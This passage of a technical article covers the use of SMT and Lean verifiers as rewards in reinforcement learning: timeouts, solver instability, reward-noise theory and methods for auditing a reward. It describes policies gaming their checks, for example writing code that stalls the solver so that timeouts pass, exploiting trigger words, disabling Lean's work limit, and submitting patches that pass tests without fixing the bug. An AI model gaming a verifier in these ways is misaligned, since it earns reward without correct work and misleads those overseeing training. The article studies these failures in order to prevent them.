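They attribute the 5-second result to having too few successes to learn from, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer than that. They hypothesise that the advantage over 30 seconds arises because discarding slow proofs teaches the policy to write short, standard ones, which generalise better.

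The experiment doesn't test that hypothesis separately. Average proof length stayed stable in the main 15-second run rather than falling. Chance is another possible explanation, since training gained at most 2.5 points and the reported standard deviations reach 0.8. Training with a 30-second limit and an explicit penalty for length would be a more direct test.

The scoring also gave steps in a timed-out proof 0, while steps in a rejected proof received −0.05 or −0.1. On a theorem that no attempt proved, training therefore discouraged the steps from rejected proofs but not those from timed-out ones.

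The best limit for Lean is a poor guide to the best limit for an SMT verifier. A longer Lean proof usually takes longer to check, but an SMT solver has to search for its answer, so its running time can have little to do with the length of the query. In an extreme case that Balázs Benics, a developer of the Clang compiler's bug-finding tool, describes in *[analyzer][RFC] Taming Z3 query times*, Z3 answered a query of about 120 lines in a couple of milliseconds, but was still running after an hour on the same query with about ten more lines. Extra annotations can also make a Dafny program faster to verify, so a short limit won't necessarily favour short programs. Ma and colleagues used limits of 30 and 90 seconds for their verifiers.

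### When a trivial edit causes a timeout

Solver instability means that a change with no effect on a query's meaning can turn a proof into a timeout. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) describes a function that adds two fractions. Dafny could prove the result correct until someone added a line that stored the same sum in an unused variable.

Zhou and colleagues built their tool, also called Mariposa, to measure how common this is. They took 17,043 queries from six verification projects and made 60 variants of each in three ways: reordering its statements, renaming its symbols, and changing the solver's random seed. They called a query unstable if the solver proved some variants but not others within 60 seconds, using cutoffs of 5% and 95%. Later studies used similar methods on other kinds of queries:

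| Queries | Solver | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Six verification projects | Z3 | 2.6% (0.2% to 5.0% by project) |
| Two Verus projects | Z3 | 0% to 1.4% |
| Bounded checking, random sample | Z3 | 8% |
| Bounded checking, random sample | cvc5 | 6% |
| Bounded checking, hard queries | Z3 | 29% |
| Bounded checking, hard queries | cvc5 | 9% |

The Verus figures come from *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025), which notes that programs in Verus, a verifier for Rust, tend to be more stable than those in similar tools. The last four rows come from *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026), in which Evans, Hansen and Shorter reordered the statements in queries from the bounded checker ESBMC and allowed 20 minutes per run. "Hard" means that at least one of the two solvers had timed out on the original query. The figure for cvc5 on hard queries is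 low because the solver consistently failed on most of them, not because it was reliable. It solved only 9% of the reordered versions.

Even if only 2.6% of queries are unstable, many programs can be affected, because one program may need dozens of queries. If each program needs 20 and each query's stability is independent of the others, 41% of programs contain at least one unstable query. Unstable queries probably cluster in difficult programs, which would lower that share. But Zhou and colleagues studied finished projects whose developers had already repaired the worst cases, and a policy's first drafts are likely to be less stable.

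Raising the time limit helps only somewhat. When Zhou and colleagues raised it to 150 seconds, the solver proved more of the queries that had always timed out, but the share of unstable queries stayed about the same. Reordering a query can help more than allowing more time. Evans and colleagues found queries that took nearly 16 minutes as written and almost no time after reordering.

A policy can also adapt to the quirks of one solver version. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this in human-written projects, which were often less stable under newer versions of Z3 than under the one their developers had used. Between two releases, 285 queries became unstable, and two small changes to how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement accounted for 192 of them. Training is likely to produce the same dependence, since it reinforces whatever wording the current version proves. Designers should keep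 the solver version fixed during a run and recheck some outputs with other seeds or another version.

Some instability may be avoidable. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, a later study by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, attributes 78% of instability to facts in the query that the proof doesn't need, and proposes filtering them out. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) rewrites queries into a standard form, so that programs differing only in names or order are more likely to get the same verdict. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suspect that instability often comes from fixable engineering problems in solvers and verifiers.

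### Limiting time or limiting work

A wall-clock limit stops the solver after a set number of seconds, so the verdict depends partly on the machine. A resource limit stops it after a set amount of counted work, so in principle the result is the same on fast and slow machines. cvc5's *Resource limits* lists the operations that count towards the limit, such as simplifying the formula, trying a value, or restarting the search.

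The count is only a rough guide to running time, as Lopes, the lead developer of Alive2, warned Clang's developers (Lopes (2020), in *[analyzer][z3] Limit Z3 without timeouts*). Z3's counter adds up operations from very different algorithms, so the same limit might stop one query after 10 seconds and another after a minute. Benics later found no useful correlation between the count and running time across more than 200 C and C++ projects. Some queries ran for over an hour while adding almost nothing to the count.

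A training run therefore needs both a resource limit and a wall-clock limit. The resource limit should stop most queries that run too long, with a much longer wall-clock limit to stop those that the resource counter misses. If a check reaches the wall-clock limit, the system can repeat it on an idle machine before scoring it zero.

Results can still be unstable under a resource limit. Repeating a query gives the same resource count, but a trivial change to the query may give a different one. The documentation for Darum, a tool for diagnosing unreliable Dafny proofs, describes the resource use of verifying a piece of code as a sample from a probability distribution. The counts also change between solver versions, so an upgrade can change rewards even if the limit stays the same.

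In cvc5, `rlimit` covers the whole life of a solver process, while `rlimit-per` applies to each query separately. If the reward system reuses one process for many programs, `rlimit` leaves less of the budget for each program than for the one before it. A limit is also unsafe if the submitted file can change it. Lean has its own work limit, but the example prompts in Kim and Yun turn it off with the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, so the 15-second timeout applies instead. In a setup that relied on Lean's limit, a policy able to write that line could give itself unlimited time.

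### How one program gets different rewards

Machine load is the simplest cause. With a 15-second limit, a proof that takes 12 seconds on an idle machine passes, but if load makes it take 30% longer, it needs 15.6 seconds and times out. Suppose a group of eight contains two identical copies of this program and six programs that the verifier refutes. If both copies pass, each gets an advantage of +1.73. If one runs on a busy machine and times out, it gets −0.38 and the other gets +2.65, so a single update both reinforces and penalizes the same text. The policy also affects the load, because a batch with many difficult programs slows other checks on the same machines.

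The effect of a time limit depends on the hardware, as Clang's developers found when they shortened the limit for Z3. Clang's static analyzer uses Z3 to discard false bug reports, and Benics's measurements had suggested that a 300-millisecond limit would affect about 0.01% of queries. On slower machines, the shorter limit removed many more reports, and identical runs gave different results. The project then restored the 15-second limit, as LLVM's *[analyzer][Z3] Restore the original timeout of 15s (#118291)* explains.

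One developer still got different results from identical runs when only the resource limit was on, and the differences disappeared when all the limits were off. The resource limit may not be the cause, since other parts of the tool also behave randomly, but the result is a reason to test a supposedly deterministic setup by running it twice.

Caching can make a chance timeout permanent. Suppose the verifier has a 60% chance of proving a correct program within the time limit. Without a cache, each copy of the program gets a new chance. If the cache stores every verdict, a timeout on the first copy gives all later copies zero reward. If it stores only proofs, the verifier tries each new copy until one attempt succeeds, and every later copy earns full reward.

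A cache can also save time without storing verdicts. *Kimina Lean Server*, a system for checking proofs during training, keeps imported libraries loaded between requests. If the time limit includes loading, a proof that arrives just after another with the same imports has more time left for checking. Starting the clock after the imports have loaded removes this difference.

Retries reduce the randomness. Benics proposed them after the trouble with the 300-millisecond limit, and reported in *[analyzer][RFC] Retry Z3 crosscheck queries on timeout* that they made results 80% to 90% more stable from run to run. Another developer asked why not allow one longer attempt instead. Benics replied that most queries are quick and the slow ones are often slow every time, so neither group makes results vary much. Retries help with queries that are slow only some of the time. Benics (2025), in *[clang]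 [analyzer] Retry UNDEF Z3 queries 2 times by default (PR #120239)*, set the default at two retries, each with the full 15 seconds.

When the verifier supplies a reward, the benefit of retrying depends on why programs time out. In the example with two styles, the verifier proved 60% of slow-style programs. If each of these programs has an independent 60% chance of being proved on each attempt, two retries raise its chance to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, close to the rate for the quick style. But if 60% of the programs always pass and the other 40% always time out, retries change nothing. Repeating a query with the same seed and resource limit should also give the same answer, so a retry needs a new seed.

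Retries don't make a sound verifier accept wrong programs, but they take time. With two retries, a program that always times out uses three times the limit, and the policy may be producing many such programs. Every program should be allowed the same number of attempts, whatever the load, because otherwise retries become another source of unequal rewards.

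## Predicting what the errors will do to training

Some verifier errors only slow training, while others leave the policy worse than when it started. If the errors are random, a short calculation predicts the outcome from two error rates. The calculation doesn't work for errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

### Random errors shrink the learning signal

Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction a of incorrect outputs and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, and no other property of an output affects its chances. With rewards of 1 and 0:

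```
average reward of a correct output     =  1 − b
average reward of an incorrect output  =  a
difference                             =  1 − a − b  =  J
```

Statisticians call J Youden's index. A verifier that accepts 5% of incorrect outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.75. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0.

GRPO compares each output with its group. If a share c of the policy's outputs is correct, then:

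```
average reward of all outputs   =  a + J × c
correct output minus average    =  J × (1 − c)
incorrect output minus average  =  −J × c
```

A perfect verifier would give 1 − c and −c, so random errors just multiply both numbers by J. The rate a no longer appears as a separate term, because giving every output the same bonus doesn't change how they compare.

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a large group this is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the average reward, so the advantage of a correct output exceeds that of an incorrect one by J / √(q(1 − q)).

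### Learning, drifting and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this gap into a theory of how a policy changes during training. In its simplest form, the theory follows p, the share of incorrect outputs on one task:

```
rate of change of p  =  −η × J / √(q(1 − q)) × p² × (1 − p)²
```

Here η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, incorrect outputs gradually disappear. If J is below 0, they gradually replace the correct ones. If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving. The factors p² and (1 − p)² make change slow when nearly all outputs are wrong or nearly all are right, and a policy that never produces a correct output can't start learning.

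To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They treated the test results as the truth and flipped some of them at random before computing the reward. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems. The table gives the averages over five runs after 1,410 training steps:

| J | Incorrect outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Problems solved |
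|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The collapse at J = −0.1 is larger than one would expect from such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the policy got worse, its responses may have grown until they hit the length limit, which earned them zero reward and lowered the real J further.

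The theory also predicts that as long as J is positive, errors affect only the speed of learning, not the final accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish this, because none of the noisy runs had reached the clean run's accuracy when training stopped. The prediction also assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model, but many training setups, including Tulu's, have one. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that a lower J moves this point closer to the starting model. In these setups, random errors therefore lower the final accuracy too.

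### Why the two errors differed at the same J

In the two runs with a J of 0.3, accepting incorrect outputs harmed training more than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula predicts the opposite, with mistakes disappearing faster when the verifier never rejects a correct output.

The standard deviation gives a better explanation. At the start of the experiment, with 12.8% of outputs correct, the formulas above give these gaps in advantage between correct and incorrect outputs:

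| Verifier | Average reward | Gap in very large groups | Gap in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.13 | 2.99 | 2.26 |
| Rejects 70% of correct outputs | 0.04 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| Accepts 70% of incorrect outputs | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

When passes are rare, GRPO gives each one a large advantage, and a strict verifier, which errs only by rejecting too much, keeps them rare. With groups of eight, as in the experiment, the strict verifier still does better, but it loses most of this benefit because 73% of its groups contain no pass and so provide no learning signal.

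For random errors, unsound acceptance does more harm than spurious rejection on hard tasks, where fewer than half of the outputs are correct. The order reverses on easier tasks, once more than half are correct. At 87.2% correct, the two rows of faulty verifiers would swap their gaps.

### When the policy changes J

This theory assumes that every incorrect output is equally likely to pass. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors random if they depend only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if they depend on something else about the task or the output, such as a keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

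Most SMT verifier errors are systematic. Suppose the reward treats timeouts as passes, correct outputs always pass, and 1% of incorrect outputs are hard to check. If 95% of those time out and the verifier rejects all other incorrect outputs, it accepts 0.95% of incorrect outputs. J, the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the rate for incorrect ones, is then about 0.99, which looks nearly perfect. If training raises the hard share to 90%, the same verifier accepts 85.5% of incorrect outputs and J falls to about 0.15.

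The simple model used for the quick and slow coding styles, in which each approach spreads in proportion to its average reward, shows how quickly this could happen. Say an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise produces an incorrect output that the verifier refutes, so it earns 0.20 on average, while an output that stalls the solver earns 0.95:

| Round | Hard-to-check share of incorrect outputs | J | Average reward | Correct outputs |
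|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.82 | 0.32 | 17% |
| 3 | 52% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 11% |
| 4 | 84% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1% |

The reward more than quadruples while correct outputs almost disappear, even though J is positive in every row and the theory for random errors would therefore predict steady improvement. J compares correct outputs with incorrect ones, but the policy can only choose between attempting the task honestly and stalling, and stalling earns nearly five times as much reward.

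Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive general conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls when the verifier is fixed. They also show that the data a training run normally produces are not, in general, enough to reveal the errors the verifier accepts. Finding those errors requires extra information about correctness, such as audits.

The model above is pessimistic in one way, because it holds the success rate of honest attempts at 20%. That rate usually rises in real training, and the outcome depends partly on whether honest attempts or attempts to exploit the verifier improve first.

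### Verifiers with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by planting them in a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract a few decimal numbers, so the true answer was always available. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a close relative of GRPO. The table gives the share of correct answers on new problems:

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
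|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

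With "python" as the trigger (last row), Qwen ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier and 20.6% before training.

The 10% tolerance and the word "Certainly" produced a plateau instead. With the tolerance, the verifier was accepting almost every incorrect answer by about step 50. The answers within nearly every group then received the same reward, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from.

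Both keywords are equally easy to type, but "python" did much more damage than "Certainly" because it changed the rest of the answer more. After opening with "Certainly", the policy mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", it wrote a program and made up its output, since it had no way to run code.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the untrained model's outputs that contain the trigger, compute the advantage each would get from a perfect verifier, and average them. A negative number means that outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than the others. They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

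| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final share correct | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% | To repeat the prompt endlessly |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% | To solve the problem without the phrase |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% | To use the phrase in mostly correct solutions |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% | To use the phrase in mostly correct solutions |

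Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Rarer ones tended to fade, because correct answers earned reward without them. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even when rare, because they spread along with correct solutions.

The initial error rate did not reliably predict how the errors would affect training. Egashira and colleagues removed one side of the tolerance, so that the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse. The verifier then accepted fewer incorrect answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed every answer in one direction.

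### Triggers that don't always work

In further runs, the trigger "python" earned an undeserved reward only some of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen started to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

This is somewhat encouraging for defences such as random loop bounds. With a bound drawn from 2 to 9, a program that first fails in its third iteration passes one time in eight, so training might never reinforce it. But a program that first fails in its ninth passes seven times in eight, more often than the trigger worked when it still caused serious delay. The arithmetic task was also easy to learn. Honest attempts initially earned about 0.2, less than the trigger did, and presumably overtook it before it could spread. On a task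 where honest attempts keep failing, a trigger that works half the time could still spread.

Some verifier errors are hard for a policy to trigger, even when triggering them always earns reward. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, most training runs were only delayed, and the policy usually exploited the error less than 30% of the time. Solver running time may be similarly hard to control, since the policy can't measure it while writing. But the policy doesn't need precise control if any sufficiently difficult formula triggers the error.

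The result also depends on the policy. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a model already trained to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It never produced the word, so its training matched a run with no errors. An error rate measured with one model may therefore be a poor guide to another model trained with the same verifier.

### Escaping rejection

Systematic rejections did much less damage, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. OLMo repeated English words in a way that fooled the language detector. Both models improved slowly at first, but neither collapsed.

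An SMT reward that scores timeouts as failures puts the same kind of pressure on a policy to change its style. Changing style helps only if there is another way to write a correct answer. Egashira and colleagues note that if the verifier rejects every answer on some topic, the policy learns nothing on that topic.

### Occasional access to the truth

Egashira and colleagues also alternated the faulty verifier with an oracle, a more trustworthy check (here, the perfect verifier). Using the oracle in one step out of ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required the oracle in every second step. When the oracle was used less often, the policy still collapsed, only slightly more slowly.

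In most cases the oracle didn't remove the trigger. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so all its outputs passed the faulty verifier. The steps scored by that verifier then had no effect, and the policy learned only from the steps scored by the oracle. The policy can do this with a trigger like "Certainly", which can appear in a correct answer, but not with one that is itself a mistake, such as a loop that stops too early.

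The broad pattern held across three random seeds, three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But all the triggers were artificial, and the task was simple arithmetic. A trigger word is also easier to find by chance than a solver bug, though perhaps not much easier than a loop that goes wrong after its second iteration.

### Good enough or destructive?

Two papers with opposite titles show how much the type of error matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and flipped the test results for a whole group of outputs at once. With 20% of groups flipped, the policy's late-training score stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, though the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 30% flipped, the score stayed within about two points, and at 40% performance fell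 substantially.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tolerance of reward errors in mathematics. Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's best score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, only from 75.85% to 72.02%. At 50%, training failed, as the theory predicts for J = 0.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion by training on answer keys filled with the base model's wrong answers. When they rechecked an existing dataset of supposedly wrong answers, they found that at least 16% were right, which had made earlier results look too good. A model trained on only truly wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers. Even 10% wrong answers lowered scores by about 1.5 points on average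 across their benchmarks.

Most of the disagreement comes from researchers using "noise" for different kinds of error. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so if a fraction f of groups is flipped, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times its normal value. At f = 0.2, the policy still gets 60% of the signal, in the right direction. If the flips are redrawn each time a task comes up, the errors also average out. Errors from a wrong answer key don't, because the key gives the same wrong verdict every time. In Zhu and Kang's data, wrong keys also rewarded mistakes that the model was already likely to make, so the average reward during training was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the correct ones.

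An SMT verifier rarely produces the less harmful kind of noise, which reverses every verdict in one group and leaves the next group correct. A chance timeout affects individual outputs, and Plesner and colleagues found that errors of this kind did more harm. Qwen's best score was 0.864 when they flipped the verdicts on 10% of individual programs and 0.891 when they flipped those for 10% of groups, although this comparison rests on only two runs. Lv and colleagues had argued instead that flipping individual outputs would hardly matter. A bad specification, by contrast, causes the same mistake each time, like a wrong answer key.

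Differences in setup explain some of the remaining variation in results. Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answers, and Qwen's score still peaked at 70.21% before declining. A score of 72% with 40% of rewards flipped is therefore weak evidence that the policy was learning from the correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, tolerated much less noise and, according to Gupta and Joshi, collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues did not apply noise to the penalty for badly formatted answers, which may be why their policy improved even when half the groups were flipped.

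J doesn't explain Zhu and Kang's results well either. If every answer key is wrong, a correct answer never earns reward and some incorrect answers do, so J is negative and the theory predicts collapse. Yet the trained model was more accurate than the starting model when each had one attempt per problem. It did worse only when they had several attempts, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

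Naturally occurring errors have this effect too. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for writing database queries, found mistakes in 62% of them, and corrected those mistakes. Models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the original set.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their survey of 58 studies that the kind of mistake a verifier makes affects training more than how often it makes one. Random mistakes usually just slow the policy's progress, but they can also reduce final accuracy when training time is limited or a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. This evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

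### Which direction does more harm?

When errors are exploitable, wrongly accepting outputs is clearly worse for training than wrongly rejecting them. In Egashira and colleagues' main experiments, only systematic false acceptance caused plateaus or collapse, while systematic false rejection caused delays. Arunkumar and colleagues similarly found that generous rewards do more damage than strict ones.

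The evidence on random errors is mixed. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, accepting incorrect outputs was worse than rejecting correct ones. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs with 50% random errors, accepting incorrect answers was slightly worse for Qwen, but rejecting correct answers was worse for OLMo by more than 7 points. These results may be consistent, because Qwen and OLMo both began below 50% correct and ended well above it, so each kind of error should have done more harm than the other during part of training.

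Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their design could not show which error is worse. For each group, they decided separately whether to turn all passes into failures and whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these happens, every output gets the same reward and the group has no effect on training. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. Swapping the two rates does not change the probability of either case, so a difference between swapped settings is not evidence that one error is worse.

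### What to expect from an SMT reward

By analogy with these experiments, the main errors of an SMT reward should have quite different effects:

| Error | Can the policy influence it? | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance timeouts, scored as failures | Very little | Slower learning |
| Timeouts common in one coding style, scored as failures | Yes, by changing style | A delay, then a drift to other styles |
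| Timeouts on every correct solution to a task, scored as failures | No | No learning on that task |
| Timeouts scored as passes | Yes, by writing code that is hard to check | Plateau or collapse |
| Specification that a trivial program meets | Yes, easily | Plateau or collapse on that task |
| Faults past the loop bound | Yes, with ordinary code | Plateau, possibly collapse |
| Solver bug on rare formulas | Only if it finds the trigger | Little, unless the bug also spreads with good code |

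A loop bound resembles the 10% tolerance in the arithmetic task, because the verifier accepts programs that are nearly right. Training would improve the policy until its code works for short runs, and then stall. Adding a reward for speed makes the bound more like the one-sided tolerance, because the speed reward keeps pushing the policy towards programs that skip the later iterations.

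## Auditing the reward before training

Whether a verifier's errors slow training or wreck it depends on which outputs trigger them, and a designer can learn much of that before training starts. The audit has four steps:

1. Collect outputs from the starting policy.
2. Add programs that are deliberately wrong, trivial or slow to check, and correct programs written in unusual ways.
3. Run the reward and a stricter check on every output.
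4. Report each kind of error, and the timeout rate, separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

### Outputs from the starting policy

The first mistakes a reward has to catch in training are those the starting policy already makes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested how well those mistakes predict where a reward will go wrong. The reward was a suite of about three tests for each of 250 short Python problems. Before training, the study sampled 16 programs per problem from the 1.5-billion-parameter starting policy and counted those that passed these tests but failed a suite of about 100 others.

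Wrong programs later earned reward mostly on the problems that looked leakiest in this audit (rank correlation 0.80). The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps. The leaky tests also did little harm, as the model's final score on new problems was only 0.20 points below that of a model trained on the larger suite.

That was a short run with a small model, which apparently learned no new tricks during training. Still, drawing a few samples per task takes little compute and is a way to find bad tasks, including those with weak specifications. The sample should cover many tasks, because a faulty task accepts the same wrong programs every time, while another task may accept none.

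### Outputs built to fool the verifier

One way to make wrong programs is mutation, which changes a single detail of a correct program, for example by replacing `<` with `<=`. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) made 112,810 mutants of 794 Dafny programs. Dafny rejected 63.65% of them and proved 27.94%. Another 7.99% were invalid code.

The 27.94% includes many mutants that behave exactly like the original, so it is not an error rate. Amaral and colleagues spent eight hours examining 284 mutants that Dafny had proved. They found that 157 were equivalent to the original program and 77 exposed weak specifications, and they reached no conclusion about the other 50. All 77 came from five specifications.

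Only 0.42% of the mutants timed out, so ordinary mutation hardly tests how a reward handles timeouts. The designer has to build slow programs on purpose, such as ones that go wrong only on inputs the solver could find by factoring a large number. Each slow wrong program should have a correct twin that is about as hard to check. If both time out, the verdict depends on difficulty rather than correctness. It is quicker to write trivial test submissions, such as an empty file, a function that returns a constant, an unchanged copy of the input, or a program that the verifier can't parse.

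Running the verifier on unusual but correct programs can show whether it wrongly rejects them. *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018) starts with a program that verifies, makes changes that should not affect the verdict, and checks whether the verdict changes. Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Equifuzz, which tests commercial checkers for hardware designs by generating complicated designs that are equivalent to trivial ones by construction. If the checker reports that two such designs differ, it is wrong.

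A tester can also use a spurious rejection to find an unsound acceptance. Suppose a design always outputs 5, but the checker rejects that claim and gives a counterexample in which the output is 7. The tester can then run the checker on the claim that the design outputs 7. If the checker accepts it, it has certified something false. Donaldson reports that this often works, and that Equifuzz found both spurious rejections and unsound acceptances in major commercial tools.

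Random programs may be better at exposing spurious rejections than unsound acceptances. In *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) generated random Dafny programs, ran each one, and added assertions that the run had shown to be true or false. In three months on 100 machines, the project found eight bugs that made the verifier reject correct programs and three soundness bugs, which made it accept faulty ones. The tests aimed at the verifier found only bugs that caused spurious rejections. Two soundness bugs turned up while the team was testing Dafny's compilers, and the third while someone was writing down the language's rules. The programs also contained no loops, so this method could not have found faults in how a verifier handles loops.

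### Running two checks side by side

The audit should run the reward exactly as training will, with the same time limit, cache and machine load. The stricter check can use a larger bound, a second solver or an unbounded proof. If the specification is executable, it is also worth running the program on concrete inputs.

Comparing two checks can't reveal a fault they share. Irfan and colleagues found that all four of Dafny's compilers translated "is a superset of" as "is a subset of". Comparing the compilers would never have exposed the error, but the verifier did because it used the right definition. Similarly, checking against the same specification twice doesn't test the specification.

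The stricter check can also be wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a language model wrote new tests to block incorrect fixes for real software bugs, and 61.9% of those tests failed on the developers' own fix. Designers should run the stricter check on programs they know to be correct before relying on it.

Even when a stricter check is sound, somebody has to examine its disagreements with the reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reviewed all 2,821 outputs that had earned reward in its main runs but failed the larger suite, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. In Rajan's study, a language model tried to write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the bug. When the prompt did not include the developers' fix, 31% of the model's successful "exploits" were that fix. Counting every disagreement as an error would have made these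 rewards look much worse than they were.

Some outputs will remain undecided and belong in a separate column. Planted outputs help here because the designer knows which are correct without running any checker.

### Reporting the errors

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 outputs from the starting policy and settles which are correct:

| Output | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
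| Correct | 340 | 12 | 48 | 400 |
| Incorrect | 6 | 576 | 18 | 600 |

The overall timeout rate is 6.6%, but it is 12% for correct outputs and 3% for incorrect ones. The error rates depend on how the reward scores those timeouts:

| A timeout earns | Unsound acceptance | Spurious rejection | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 15% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 4% | 3% | 0.93 |

Rewarding timeouts gives a higher J only because this policy doesn't yet write many wrong programs that stall the solver, so J alone is not enough reason to reward them. The planted slow programs would expose the danger of rewarding such programs. Their results should appear in a separate table, because combining them with results from the policy's own outputs would give a rate that depends mostly on how many programs the designer planted.

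An audit should also state the denominator of every rate. In the example, the verifier proved 1% of the incorrect outputs, and 1.7% of the outputs it proved were incorrect (6 of 346). On harder tasks, where only 40 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the same verifier would prove about 34 correct outputs and 10 incorrect ones, so 22% of the proved outputs would be incorrect. The hack rate in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* is also a share of the verified programs, counting those that changed the specification or used a forbidden construct.

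In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a language model translated programs into C, and the bounded verifier CBMC checked them for violations. CBMC produced 72 counterexamples, 65 of them genuine, for a set that included 103 buggy programs. A reward given whenever CBMC found no counterexample could therefore have accepted as many as 38 of the 103. The seven false counterexamples came mostly from faulty preconditions.

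### Planted bugs and simple search

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied this method to verifiers with planted bugs. Ray wrote a buggy and a strict verifier for each of three kinds of task: arithmetic problems, tool calls (structured requests, such as one to schedule an event), and small Python functions. The buggy arithmetic verifier took the first number in the response as the answer. The buggy tool-call verifier checked that the required fields were present but ignored their values, and the buggy code verifier accepted a program that merely printed the expected result.

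A fuzzer then produced wrong outputs of many types. Both verifiers scored each one, and Ray counted the cases that the buggy verifier accepted and the strict one rejected. The averages over ten runs were:

| Task | Buggy verifier accepts | Strict verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.2% of wrong outputs | 0% |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 55.7% | 0% |

The size of these rates means little, since Ray planted the bugs and designed the strict versions to block them. The effect of each repair is more informative. For arithmetic, requiring a "Final answer" marker cut false acceptance from 83.3% to 23.3%. Checking for contradictory answers then changed nothing, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. Someone auditing an SMT reward could likewise add the unwinding assertion, the specification check and the ban on assumptions one at a time to see what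 each changes.

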